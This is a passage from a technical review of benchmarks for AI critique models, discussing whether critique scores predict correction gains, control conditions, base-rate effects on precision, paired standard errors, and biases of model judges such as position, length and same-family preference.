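Lan and colleagues tested this by giving two correctors feedback from three sources: a weak model, a stronger model, and the human-checked references. The table shows the score out of ten for each source's feedback and the share of maths and code items that each corrector passed after receiving it.

| Source of feedback | Mark for feedback | InternLM2-20B | Llama2-70B |
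|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 2.24 | 7.15% | 5.33% |
| Stronger model | 7.53 | 10.33% | 12.47% |
| Human-checked references | 8 (fixed by the judge's instructions) | 50.50% | 42.34% |

The marks rank the sources correctly for both correctors, but they poorly predict how much each source helps. An increase in the mark from 2.24 to 7.53 came with gains of 3 and 7 points in the two pass rates, while the increase from 7.53 to 8 came with gains of 40 and 30 points. From the marks alone, a reader would expect the stronger model's feedback to be nearly as useful as the references.

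The stronger model's feedback may have hardly helped. In a related comparison on the same kinds of task, models passed 14.44% of the items on average when they corrected responses without feedback, and 13.01% when they first wrote their own. Both correctors in the table did worse than 14.44% with the stronger model's feedback. The averages may cover other models, so this doesn't prove that the feedback did harm, but it suggests that feedback can score 7.53 and still give no benefit.

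Lin and colleagues instead compared different models and found that those better at critique are generally better at correction too. We would expect this if larger and better-trained models are better at most things, even if no corrector ever read a critique. They also found that models often spot an error and then fail to fix it. For Ann's change, a model might see that 42.80 can't be right, since twelve $3 pens would then cost only $7.20, and it would get a full verdict score even if it couldn't work out the discounted price.

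### Whether the human feedback gives the answer away

The jump from about 10% to 50% may occur because the human-checked references diagnose the errors much better than the model critiques do, or because they contain so much of the solution that the corrector has little left to do.

The annotators deleted direct mentions of the right answers from the maths and code references, but the references can still help the corrector a lot. Critique B of the pens problem doesn't include the answer, 21.20, but it gives the price as 28.80, so the corrector only has to subtract that from 50. A code critique that includes the missing condition and the line where it belongs gives the corrector almost the whole fix.

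The correctors failed about half the items or more even with this feedback, so they can't usually have been able to just copy an answer from it. It's unclear how much, if at all, intermediate results such as 28.80 helped them. One way to find out would be to remove every corrected value from the references, keep the description of each error, and run the correctors again.

A critic that can supply the right price helps the user, but such help weakens the result as evidence that better diagnosis produces better corrections. A critic that knows the solution can improve the correction without explaining the error. The comparison with model critics is also uneven, since the models had to find the answers themselves.

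### Better critiques help on average

A revision can improve on the original for reasons that have nothing to do with the critique, because a model asked to revise its work may make it better anyway. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the writing tasks of WritingBench. Its original responses scored 72.33 out of 100. The same model then revised the same responses under several conditions:

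| What the corrector reads | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| A critique written for a different response | +0.55 |
| No critique | +0.97 |
| One general critique, the same for every response | +1.01 |
| Critique by gpt-oss-120B, without special training | +1.49 |
| Critique by an 8B critic trained to write highly rated critiques | +1.90 |
| Critique by an 8B critic trained to produce better revisions | +2.11 |
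| Critique by an 8B critic trained on the whole exchange | +2.78 |

In the last row, the critic's reward came from a judge that read the response, critique and revision together. It checked whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the corrector followed it, and whether that part of the response improved. The critiques in the first row came from the same critic but were about other responses. They were no worse written, yet they helped less than no critique. The gain therefore depends on the critique's points about the particular response.

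A second attempt without a critique gains 0.97, about a third of the largest gain with a critique (2.78) and about two thirds of the gain with gpt-oss-120B's critiques (1.49). If a study reported only the improvement after critique, the 0.97 would be wrongly counted as the critic's contribution.

Another way to test the claim is to start with good critiques and make them worse. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, did this with critiques of video captions. A model drafts a caption, a trained annotator writes what is wrong with it and how to fix it, and the model uses this critique to rewrite the caption. The annotator revises the critique until the new caption is accurate. In one critique, for example, the annotator points out that a surfer starts in a crouch, not on his knees, and that his shorts have no red patch.

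The researchers then had language models introduce one kind of fault at a time into the critiques. The models made critiques inaccurate by adding a false point or replacing a true one, so that "the man is wearing black, not white" might become "the man is wearing blue, not white". They made critiques incomplete by deleting a correction, and unhelpful by removing the remedy, which left "the man is not wearing white". The researchers trained the same model on each version and tested it on three tasks: writing captions, picking the better of two captions, and writing critiques. They scored the captions and critiques with BLEU-4, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference, on a scale of 100.

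| Critiques used in training | Captions | Choosing the better caption | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, fully checked | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Remedy removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Correction deleted | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| False point added or substituted | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro after watching the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
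| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

Each fault lowered all three scores. When trained on captions alone, without critiques or preference labels, the model scored 12.0 on captions, so inaccurate critiques removed almost all of the benefit for captions.

The experiment measures the skill of a model trained on thousands of critiques, so it doesn't show what happens when a corrector reads a single faulty one. The results in the critique column are also partly circular, because a model trained on critiques without remedies will write critiques unlike references that include them. Reviewers in the second check corrected the captions as well as the critiques, so the difference between the first two rows may be partly due to better captions.

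The table also doesn't show which kind of fault matters most, because removing the remedies changed nearly every point in a critique, while deleting a correction usually removed only one. If the critique had only one point, the deletion left just a statement that the caption was accurate, which is a false verdict as well as an omission.

The result for missing remedies does bear on the human feedback in CriticEval. Removing "black" and leaving "not white" lowered the caption score from 18.2 to 13.4, so much of a critique's value can come from supplying the right content. But Cen and colleagues estimate that 47% of the summary critiques and 49% of the question-answering critiques in OpenAI's 2022 collection (Saunders and colleagues) say what is wrong without saying how to fix it.

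These two experiments give good support to the claim about averages. They cover different tasks, one includes the necessary controls, and the other deliberately changes the critiques. The evidence is weaker for maths and code, where CriticEval's large effect depends on critiques written with access to the answers.

### Whether a score ranks critics by usefulness

To help a developer choose between critics, the score has to rank them in the same order as the quality of the corrections their critiques lead to. An average effect is not enough to show that it does.

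Research on training critics offers indirect evidence, because it shows whether improving one measure also improves the other. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* rewards a critic according to how often a judge prefers the revised response to the original, without rating the critique itself. The paper reports that, on dialogue, summarisation, question answering, maths and code, critics trained this way produced better revisions and better critiques than critics trained by more conventional methods. Kim and colleagues also tested the reverse. Their critic trained only to write highly rated critiques led to greater gains in direct revision than the much larger gpt-oss-120B (1.90 against 1.49). Critique ratings and corrections thus seem to be related whichever of them is the training target.

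The ranking of the critics is less stable. Kim and colleagues also used the same four critics to train Qwen3-8B on its own successful revisions, so that it would write better responses without a critic. The results can be compared with those for direct revision. The HelloBench column is for creative long-form writing.

| Critic | Direct revision, WritingBench | After training, WritingBench | After training, HelloBench |
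|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 73.82 | 75.41 | 50.93 |
| Trained for highly rated critiques | 74.23 | 75.18 | 49.75 |
| Trained for better revisions | 74.44 | 75.63 | 45.14 |
| Trained on the whole exchange | 75.11 | 75.96 | 53.78 |

The critic trained on the whole exchange comes first in every column, but the order of the others varies. gpt-oss-120B is last for direct revision, third after training on WritingBench, and second on HelloBench. Some of this variation is noise, particularly on HelloBench, where repeated runs varied by about two to four points. The selection of training data may also have contributed. It included only revisions that a judge preferred to the original, so a critic that sometimes gave very good advice and sometimes bad advice lost little, whereas every result counted in direct revision. One critic can therefore be better than another at producing training examples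 but worse at live corrections, so no single score can describe both uses.

The critic trained for better revisions may also have been at an unfair disadvantage because its reward had only three values, for a revision that was better than the original, about equal, or worse. The researchers sampled four critiques of each response, and if all four led to improvements, they got the same reward and the critic learned nothing from them. The judge of the whole exchange gave scores from 1 to 10, which could distinguish between four improvements. The difference between the two critics may therefore come partly from the finer scale, not only from the judge having read the critique.

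The order of critiques is also uncertain when a judge sees the whole exchange. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 exchanges (four for each of 200 prompts), it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on the order of 77.9% of the pairs in which neither judge gave a tie, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

*EnGRICH* tests this more directly by scoring the same critics on how well their critiques match human ones and on the revisions that follow. The critics compare two responses and explain which is better. GPT-5.5 then computes an F1 between each critic's explanation and the human one, using only cases in which every critic chose the right response, so that a critic cannot gain just by choosing correctly more often. For the revisions, two other models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, read the critiques and edit answers to maths problems, programming tasks and open-ended requests.

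The critic trained with the paper's own method comes first on both measures. This is encouraging, particularly since the editors were not the model that the researchers trained. But the critic was rewarded in training for covering the kinds of points that people raise, so a high match is unsurprising and the revision result is more informative. Agreement on the winner is also weak evidence that the two measures rank the other critics similarly, and with only six or seven critics, the same one would fairly often come first on two unrelated measures. Wang and colleagues got better edits by rewarding resemblance to human critiques, but their result has a similar limit because they compared only two critics.

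A benchmark can probably identify a much better critic, as CriticEval's scores did for the three sources of feedback. We lack evidence that benchmarks can correctly rank critics of similar quality. CriticEval and MetaCritique rank GPT-3.5 and Auto-J in opposite orders, and at most one of those orders can be right for a given job.

### Predicting the gain for a particular corrector

The same critique can be useful to one model and useless to another, as with the vague critique C of the pens problem. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 WritingBench examples to test how much the critic and the corrector each matter. In some comparisons they replaced a smaller critic with a larger one and kept the response and the corrector the same. In others they replaced the corrector and kept the response and the critique the same. A judge rated each critique without seeing the revision, then separately rated uptake,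 meaning how closely the revision followed the critique. The table shows how much each rating changed with the larger model, on a ten-point scale.

| What becomes larger | What stays the same | Critique rating | Uptake | Gain in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Corrector: Qwen3-4B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Corrector: Qwen3-8B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
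| Critic, 8B to 32B | Corrector: Qwen3-32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Corrector: Llama-3.2-3B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Corrector: Llama-3.1-8B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
| Corrector, 4B to 32B | Qwen3-4B's response and its critique | – | +1.296 | +0.375 |
| Corrector, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-8B's response and its critique | – | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Corrector, 3B to 70B | Llama-3.2-3B's response and its critique | – | +1.759 | +0.561 |
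| Corrector, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.1-8B's response and its critique | – | +1.094 | +0.322 |

Increasing the corrector's size from 8B to 32B added about two to three times as many points as the same increase in the critic's size. For Qwen3-8B's responses, the larger corrector added 0.314 points and the larger critic added 0.094. For Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the gains were 0.322 and 0.146.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's rating alone isn't enough to predict its usefulness. That is fair, but their figures show a stronger link between the two than this suggests. The larger critic led to a larger gain in all five comparisons. The gains were small, but so were the differences in rating, all under a third of a point. Larger rises in rating also tended to come with larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Five comparisons can't establish much, especially as the top two both involve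 Llama models and a bigger jump in critic size. Still, we would see the same numbers if the ratings were reasonably informative and the critics were too alike.

The critique also doesn't account for all of the effect of using a larger corrector. A stronger model may improve a weaker model's response without any advice, and the researchers report a no-critique control only for Qwen3-8B. The large rise in uptake suggests that the bigger models made more use of the critiques, but how much this contributed to the effect is unknown.

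Some cases show that a model can fail to fully follow a highly rated critique when it revises. For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, the 8B critic asked for a rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and Qwen3-8B made most of these changes. The 32B critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. Its critique was rated higher (9.00 against 8.33), but Qwen3-8B adopted only isolated pieces of it, and the uptake rating was lower (3.50 against 8.75). In another case, the larger critic asked for a poem of 12 to 14 lines and the revision ran to 17. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is.

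A critic can be more useful to the corrector it was trained with than to others. Kim and colleagues trained three otherwise identical critics on exchanges with different correctors, then used each to produce training examples for Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. The mismatched critics thus produced 76% and 63% of the matched critic's gain. Most of what makes a critique useful seems to carry over from one corrector to another, but scores from a benchmark that uses a single corrector could still be noticeably off.

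#### Advice that changes nothing

How the critic and corrector are organised also matters. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition maths problems. In the first, a pipeline, one copy plans, a second solves and a third reviews. The solver receives the reviewer's advice in a separate field of its prompt and can keep its answer. In the second, a group, three copies discuss a shared answer and must all approve it before submitting it.

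| Measure | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict precision | 0.861 | 0.644 |
| Verdict recall | 0.754 | 0.872 |
| Neglect rate: wrong first answers that stay the same throughout the review | 48.8% | 26.2% |
| Coupling rate: objections to a wrong answer after which the next answer is different | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Guided repair rate: wrong answers flagged by the reviewer that end up right | 5.1% | 28.6% |
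| Right answers that survive a false alarm | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer scores higher than the group on precision and on F1 (0.80 against 0.74, calculated from the table), so a benchmark that scores verdicts would rank it higher. But the group solves more problems, and Yang and colleagues point to uptake as the clearest difference between the two.

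A low coupling rate can mean that the solver ignores good advice or that it sensibly distrusts bad advice, because an objection counts as useful whenever the answer under review is wrong, whatever reason the reviewer gives. If a solver rejected critique A of the pens problem because 12 × 3 really is 36, and kept its answer of 42.80, this would be counted as ignoring a useful critique. Following A and changing 42.80 to 42.40, which is also wrong, would be counted as a success. Part of the difference also comes from the rules, since a group that has rejected an answer can't submit it without approving it again.

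The neglect rate has a similar complication. One definition in the paper limits it to answers the reviewer flagged, but the formula covers every wrong first answer, so an error the reviewer missed counts as neglect by the solver. The pipeline's reviewer missed about 25% of the wrong answers and the group missed 13%. If none of those answers changed, they would make up about half of the neglect in each system.

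Uptake also explains only part of the difference in repairs. The guided repair rate can be split into two factors:

guided repair rate = coupling rate × share of changed answers that are right.

Dividing the guided repair rate by the coupling rate gives a success rate of 15% for the pipeline (5.1/33.6) and 31% for the group (28.6/93.5). So even when an answer changed, the group was twice as likely to end with a right one. If the pipeline had the group's coupling rate but kept its own success rate, its guided repair rate would be about 14%, half the group's. These success rates are approximate because the coupling rate is based on the very next answer and the repair rate on the last one.

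The pipeline's 5.1% repair rate for flagged errors may be too low. Of all its wrong first answers, flagged or not, 11.0% ended up right. Given the recall in the table, about 29% of the unflagged errors would have to have been repaired, far more than the 5.1% of flagged ones. Perhaps the records keep the reviewer's final decision, so an error that was flagged and then repaired is counted as approved instead of flagged. The two rates may also cover different sets of reviews.

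The group's readiness to change its answers also does harm, because review made 6.5% of its right answers wrong, compared with 3.5% of the pipeline's. Net of these losses, review raised the share of right answers by 6.7 percentage points per attempt in the group and 5.8 in the pipeline. The group's overall lead therefore probably comes more from better first answers than from better use of criticism. The rates imply that about 41% of the group's first answers were wrong, compared with 64% of the pipeline's, although the pipeline's share is higher partly because it retried failed problems more often.

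Yang and colleagues also changed how the advice reaches the solver. When they required the solver to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's notes, the coupling rate fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could write the acknowledgment and still keep its answer. When they instead placed the advice directly in the solver's working context, the pipeline solved 86.3% of problems, more than the original, but its coupling rate was lower than the original, at 22.7%. Since the pipeline solved more problems with less uptake of the advice, the coupling rate, like precision, can't stand in for usefulness.

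The result reversed when a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, worked on 835 of the problems: the pipeline solved 65.6% and the group 58.7%. The pipeline's reviewer again had the higher precision (0.881 against 0.722), and the pipeline again had the lower coupling rate (9.2% against 74.2%). Choosing a system by its reviewer's precision would therefore have been right only with Gemma, and choosing by higher uptake only with gpt-oss-120b.

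These experiments compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of a critique on a fixed corrector. A proper test would collect many critiques of the same response, score them, have one corrector revise the response several times with each critique, and report how well the scores predict the gains over revision without a critique. MetaCritique's comparison of revisions comes closest, though GPT-4 is the only corrector. It supports using scores to predict which critique will help more. None of the experiments supports using a score to estimate how much a given corrector will improve.

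## How to choose, run and read a critique benchmark

Developers have to run a test or adapt an existing one to find out how much a critic will help with their own work. The right test depends on what the critic is for.

### Start with the use

Someone reading a critic's warnings needs to know how many of the real errors it finds and how many of its warnings are worth reading. Verdict recall and verdict precision measure this for whole responses, and claim precision does so for separate comments. Choosing a critic by recall alone can lead to the wrong choice, because recall doesn't count the false alarms that users of Nguyen and colleagues' reviewing website disliked most. Clicks can also be misleading, since users marked 41% of disliked comments as resolved, compared with 24% of liked ones, probably because some used the button to dismiss comments.

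For a critic that guides revision, closed-loop scoring with the intended corrector is the natural choice, with the repair and damage rates reported separately.

For a training signal, the score has to put several critiques of the same response in the right order. Kim and colleagues sample four critiques of each response and train the critic on

advantage = (score − mean of the four scores) / standard deviation of the four scores.

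If a judge scores everything two points too high, the subtraction removes the excess. Kim and colleagues' judge and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on the best of four exchanges for 89.5% of prompts. When exchanges tied for first place, any overlap between their top choices counted as agreement, so frequent ties would raise the figure.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong responses and 20% of right ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 responses:

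| | Half are wrong | 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Right responses flagged | 100 of 500 | 190 of 950 |
| Flags that are right | 400 of 500 (80%) | 40 of 230 (17%) |

The critic is the same in both columns. In general, if p is the share of responses that are wrong, b the share of wrong responses flagged and f the share of right responses flagged, then

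verdict precision = pb / (pb + (1 − p)f).

To reach 80% precision when 5% of responses are wrong, this critic could flag only 10 of the 950 right ones, or about 1%.

This can change which critic looks better. On MMPCBench, Qwen3-VL-235B caught more of the flaws than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but also objected to far more of the valid inputs. At those rates, if half the inputs were flawed, 76% of Qwen's objections and 96% of Claude's would be right. If 5% were flawed, 14% of Qwen's and 57% of Claude's would be right.

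Rare errors also make automatic correction riskier. When 95% of responses are right, the repair rate (the share of wrong responses fixed) must be at least 19 times the damage rate (the share of right responses made wrong) to keep accuracy from falling.

A benchmark can still use equal numbers of right and wrong responses, which is an efficient way to estimate both b and f. Developers should then estimate p from a random, labelled sample of the real work and recalculate the precision. The result is reliable only if real errors are about as hard to spot as those in the benchmark.

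### Choose responses like the ones to be supervised

The responses should come from the model that the critic will supervise, or from a similar one doing the same kind of work. Many published items don't meet this standard. Lin and colleagues used responses from GPT, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models, and Luo and colleagues used PaLM-2. For RealCritic, Tang and colleagues used newer models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, two of LLaMA-3.1 and a DeepSeek maths model). They discarded questions that all six models answered correctly, but a question could stay in because a single model with only 1.5 billion parameters got it wrong.

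A new benchmark can contain old responses. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses human preferences between pairs of responses in seven languages to test model judges. For 100 of its 125 English instructions, it reuses published responses from older models such as GPT-4 and Tulu 2.

Errors from older models may be too easy, in which case every good critic scores near the top and the benchmark can't tell the critics apart. They may also differ from the errors newer models make. A newer model may rarely slip in arithmetic but still misread a condition, and a critic's skill at catching arithmetic slips is weak evidence that it would notice the misreading. Running several current critics on the items will show which errors are too easy. Filtering the items with just one of the critics under test would be unfair to that critic, because only the errors it missed would be kept.

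Critics may have been trained on the published answers to public questions, such as those in GSM8K, which Luo's and Tang's teams both used. A critic that has memorized an answer can give the right verdict, and even the right correction, without following the response. The labels can leak too, and Mikhailov and colleagues warn that training judges on their data would contaminate the benchmark.

Changing the numbers in a problem can show whether a critic has memorised the answer. If Ann buys 15 pens instead of 12, they cost 36 after the discount and her change is 14. A critic that relies on remembering 21.20 from the original problem would reject a correct response to the new one. A large drop in score on changed problems suggests memorisation, provided that the new versions are no harder. Private questions written after the critic's training ended protect better against memorisation.

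### Control conditions for a closed-loop test

A response can improve after a critique without the critique having helped. To find out whether it did, developers should give the same corrector the same responses, with the same settings, and change only the advice. The last control also removes the response:

| What the corrector receives | Explanation that this can rule out |
|---|---|
| The response, with no critique | Any second attempt would have helped as much |
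| The response and a general instruction, such as "check your work" | Any prompt to look for faults would have been enough |
| The response and a critique of a different response | The style or length of the critique was enough |
| The response and a correct critique | The corrector can't use good advice |
| Only the question, to solve afresh | The corrector would have done as well without the response or the critique |

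Kim and colleagues ran the first three controls. Their general critique asked for improvements in areas such as correctness, clarity and relevance. Their best critic's own critiques beat the best control by 1.77 points. The best control is the right comparison because a critique of another response can mislead the corrector, and comparing against that control would make the real critique look more useful than it is.

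Giving the corrector a correct critique shows how much a critique can raise its score. If a corrector gets 40% of the answers right without a critique, 48% with the critic's and 60% with a correct one, the critic has achieved 8 of the 20 percentage points available. If the correct critique raised the score only to 41%, this corrector would be of little use for comparing critics. The correct critique should describe the error without giving the corrected values, because the corrector may copy them. If the response is already right, the correct critique should say so.

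A RealCritic score may reflect a model's ability to solve problems rather than criticise answers, so it should be compared with the model's score when it solves the same questions from scratch. If the critic and the corrector are different models, both should be tested this way, because the critic could solve a problem and pass on the answer. On RealCritic's GPQA items, o1-mini scored 56.3% when it solved the questions directly and 44.7% when it corrected stored responses. When correcting, none of the six models reached the 50% that copying the stored responses would have scored.

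Developers have to use the same corrector for every critic they compare. They should then repeat the whole test with a second corrector, preferably of a different size and from another company. If the critics' ranking changes, they should report both rankings, because an average would hide that the best critic depends on the corrector.

### Small differences between scores

o1-mini's 44.7% on GPQA was the best of the six, and Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct came second with 43.7%. There are only 190 items, so these scores are 85 and 83 right answers. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary if the questions were a different random sample of the same kind, is

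√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.45 × 0.55/190) = 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores of this size, it is about 5.1 points. A one-point lead therefore tells us nothing about which critic is better.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both critics saw the same items. Items that both got right, or both got wrong, don't affect the difference. If only the first critic got x items right and only the second got y, the difference is (x − y)/n and its standard error is

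√(x + y − (x − y)²/n) / n.

Suppose that one critic gets 85 of the 190 items right and another gets 71, a difference of 7.4 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Now suppose that the first critic got 18 items right that the second got wrong, and the second got 4 right that the first got wrong. The paired standard error is 2.4 points, and the lead is about three times that. Pairing helps because some items are hard for every critic, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Even with pairing, if two critics disagreed on 12% of the items, reliably detecting a true difference of one point would take roughly 9,000 items.

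*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing these paired differences with their standard errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, recall of the planted errors was 11.7 percentage points higher for the combined comments of six models than for GPT-5.5 alone, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 15.1. The interval would have been almost twice as wide if the two recall scores had been independent. Pairing helps unusually much here because the combined comments include GPT-5.5's.

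The simple formula can also make a score look too certain. Twenty errors planted in the same paper aren't twenty independent tests, so Nguyen and colleagues resampled whole papers to calculate their intervals. Critics that sample their output at random also add variation. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation programs are 40 to 60% too small. If the 3.6 points above were 50% too small, the correct figure would be 7.2.

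### Checking a model judge against people

When a model scores the critiques, people should label a random sample of the same critiques without seeing the model's scores. A judge's rank on a general test is a poor substitute for these labels. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching people's preferences but twentieth at recognising correct answers.

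Suppose that the judge only decides whether each critique is good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the labelled sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of good items it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad items it rejects. These allow a correction:

true share of good critiques = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

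If the judge accepts 90% of good critiques, 30% of bad ones and 60% overall, the true share of good critiques is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator approaches zero.

Correcting for the judge's errors can also go wrong when developers compare two critics. Suppose half of each critic's critiques are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones from either critic. It also accepts 30% of the first critic's bad critiques and 50% of the second's, so it accepts 60% and 70% overall. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on the first critic gives 50% and 67%, which makes the second critic seem much better although the two are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing error rates between models without a justification. Developers should label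 enough critiques from each critic to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

Raw agreement needs a baseline too. Mikhailov and colleagues calculated that a judge would match people 66.0% of the time by always giving the most common label for each language and criterion. Only one of the 12 judges they tested did better.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting κ, which corrects for chance, but κ also needs careful interpretation. In their results, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time on chat responses, but κ was only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally common labels, correcting 84.9% for chance would give a κ of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because the agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while κ seems to include them. Agreement and κ should be calculated on the same items.

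A sensible explanation from the judge isn't enough to validate its score. In a human check of PRIMEAPE's results, annotators read judges' explanations for verdicts that disagreed with the human label. They could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations, so most explanations were consistent with the wrong verdict.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge that gives high scores to models from its own family may be biased, or those models' responses may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing the judge's scores with independent "gold" judgements of the same responses.

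*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much judges favor responses from their own model family. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared responses by smaller models from the same four families. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's responses to other families' by 16.0 points, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi's. But those results also reflect response quality, since Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same responses, Qwen and Yi each received 7.6 points more support from their own family's judge than from the others. The effect was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

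Other results are mixed:

- Mikhailov and colleagues found a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points in 9 of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model. There were exceptions, such as LLaMA-3.3-70B, which slightly disfavoured its own responses.
- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to their own families after controlling for quality.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in any of three families.
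- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the closest to critique scoring, because the judges compared written feedback. Gemma and Llama judges favoured their families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while the Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own.

Judges' bias toward related critics is common but not universal, and usually small. It could still change the ranking of critics whose scores are close. The safest check is to score the critiques again with a judge unrelated to any of the critics and see whether the order holds. A model trained on the judge's own critiques should probably count as related, because the judge may assign its writing a higher probability. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave same-family text about twice the probability per token that they gave other text. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't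 prove the higher probability caused the effect.

Adding judges from other families doesn't make their errors independent. In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (κ of 0.46 against 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and people disagreed. The five judges' majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge.

### Order and length

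Judges that compare two critiques should see each pair in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 55.4% of the choices reversed when the order changed. Random indecision alone can't explain this, because if a judge picks a given critique with probability p regardless of its position, two independent choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Stronger judges can be much more consistent. In PRIMEAPE, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86.8%, against an average of 64.8%.

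Repeating the test in the same order won't reveal position bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet it favoured one position about 69% of the time. The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a tie if its choice changes, but this also discards any real preference on those pairs. If the judge scores one critique beside a reference, as in Lan and colleagues' validated setup for CriticEval, developers can swap the order of the two in the prompt.

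Studies disagree on whether judges prefer longer responses. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap grew to 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and choice in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one set of instructions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including Llama, preferred responses lengthened with filler, while Claude preferred the shorter versions and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

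These studies compared responses, so developers should test their judge on critiques directly. They could add true but useless remarks, such as "Ann pays with $50", to one copy of critique B and remove the explanation of the discount from another. The padded copy shouldn't score higher than the original, and the shortened one should score lower. A judge that prefers short critiques would fail the second test.

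### What a report should state

A reader can judge a claim about critique quality if the report gives:

- the intended use of the critic, and why the score suits it;
- which models wrote the responses and when, how many responses are wrong, who or what labelled them, and whether the items are public;
- the exact versions of the critic and corrector, their prompts and settings, the number of runs, and the share of outputs that the scoring program couldn't read;
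- the shares of wrong and right responses flagged, with verdict precision recalculated for the expected share of errors;
- the scores of trivial strategies, such as always saying "wrong" or copying the response;
- for closed-loop tests, the repair and damage rates, the result of every control, and the results with a second corrector;
- the number of items, paired differences between critics, and confidence intervals that say whether they cover variation between questions, runs or both;
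- for a model judge, its family and prompt, the size of the human-labelled sample, how well the people agreed, the judge's error rates for each critic, any correction applied, and the results of the order and length tests;
- a random sample of critiques with their scores, so that readers can see what the numbers reward.
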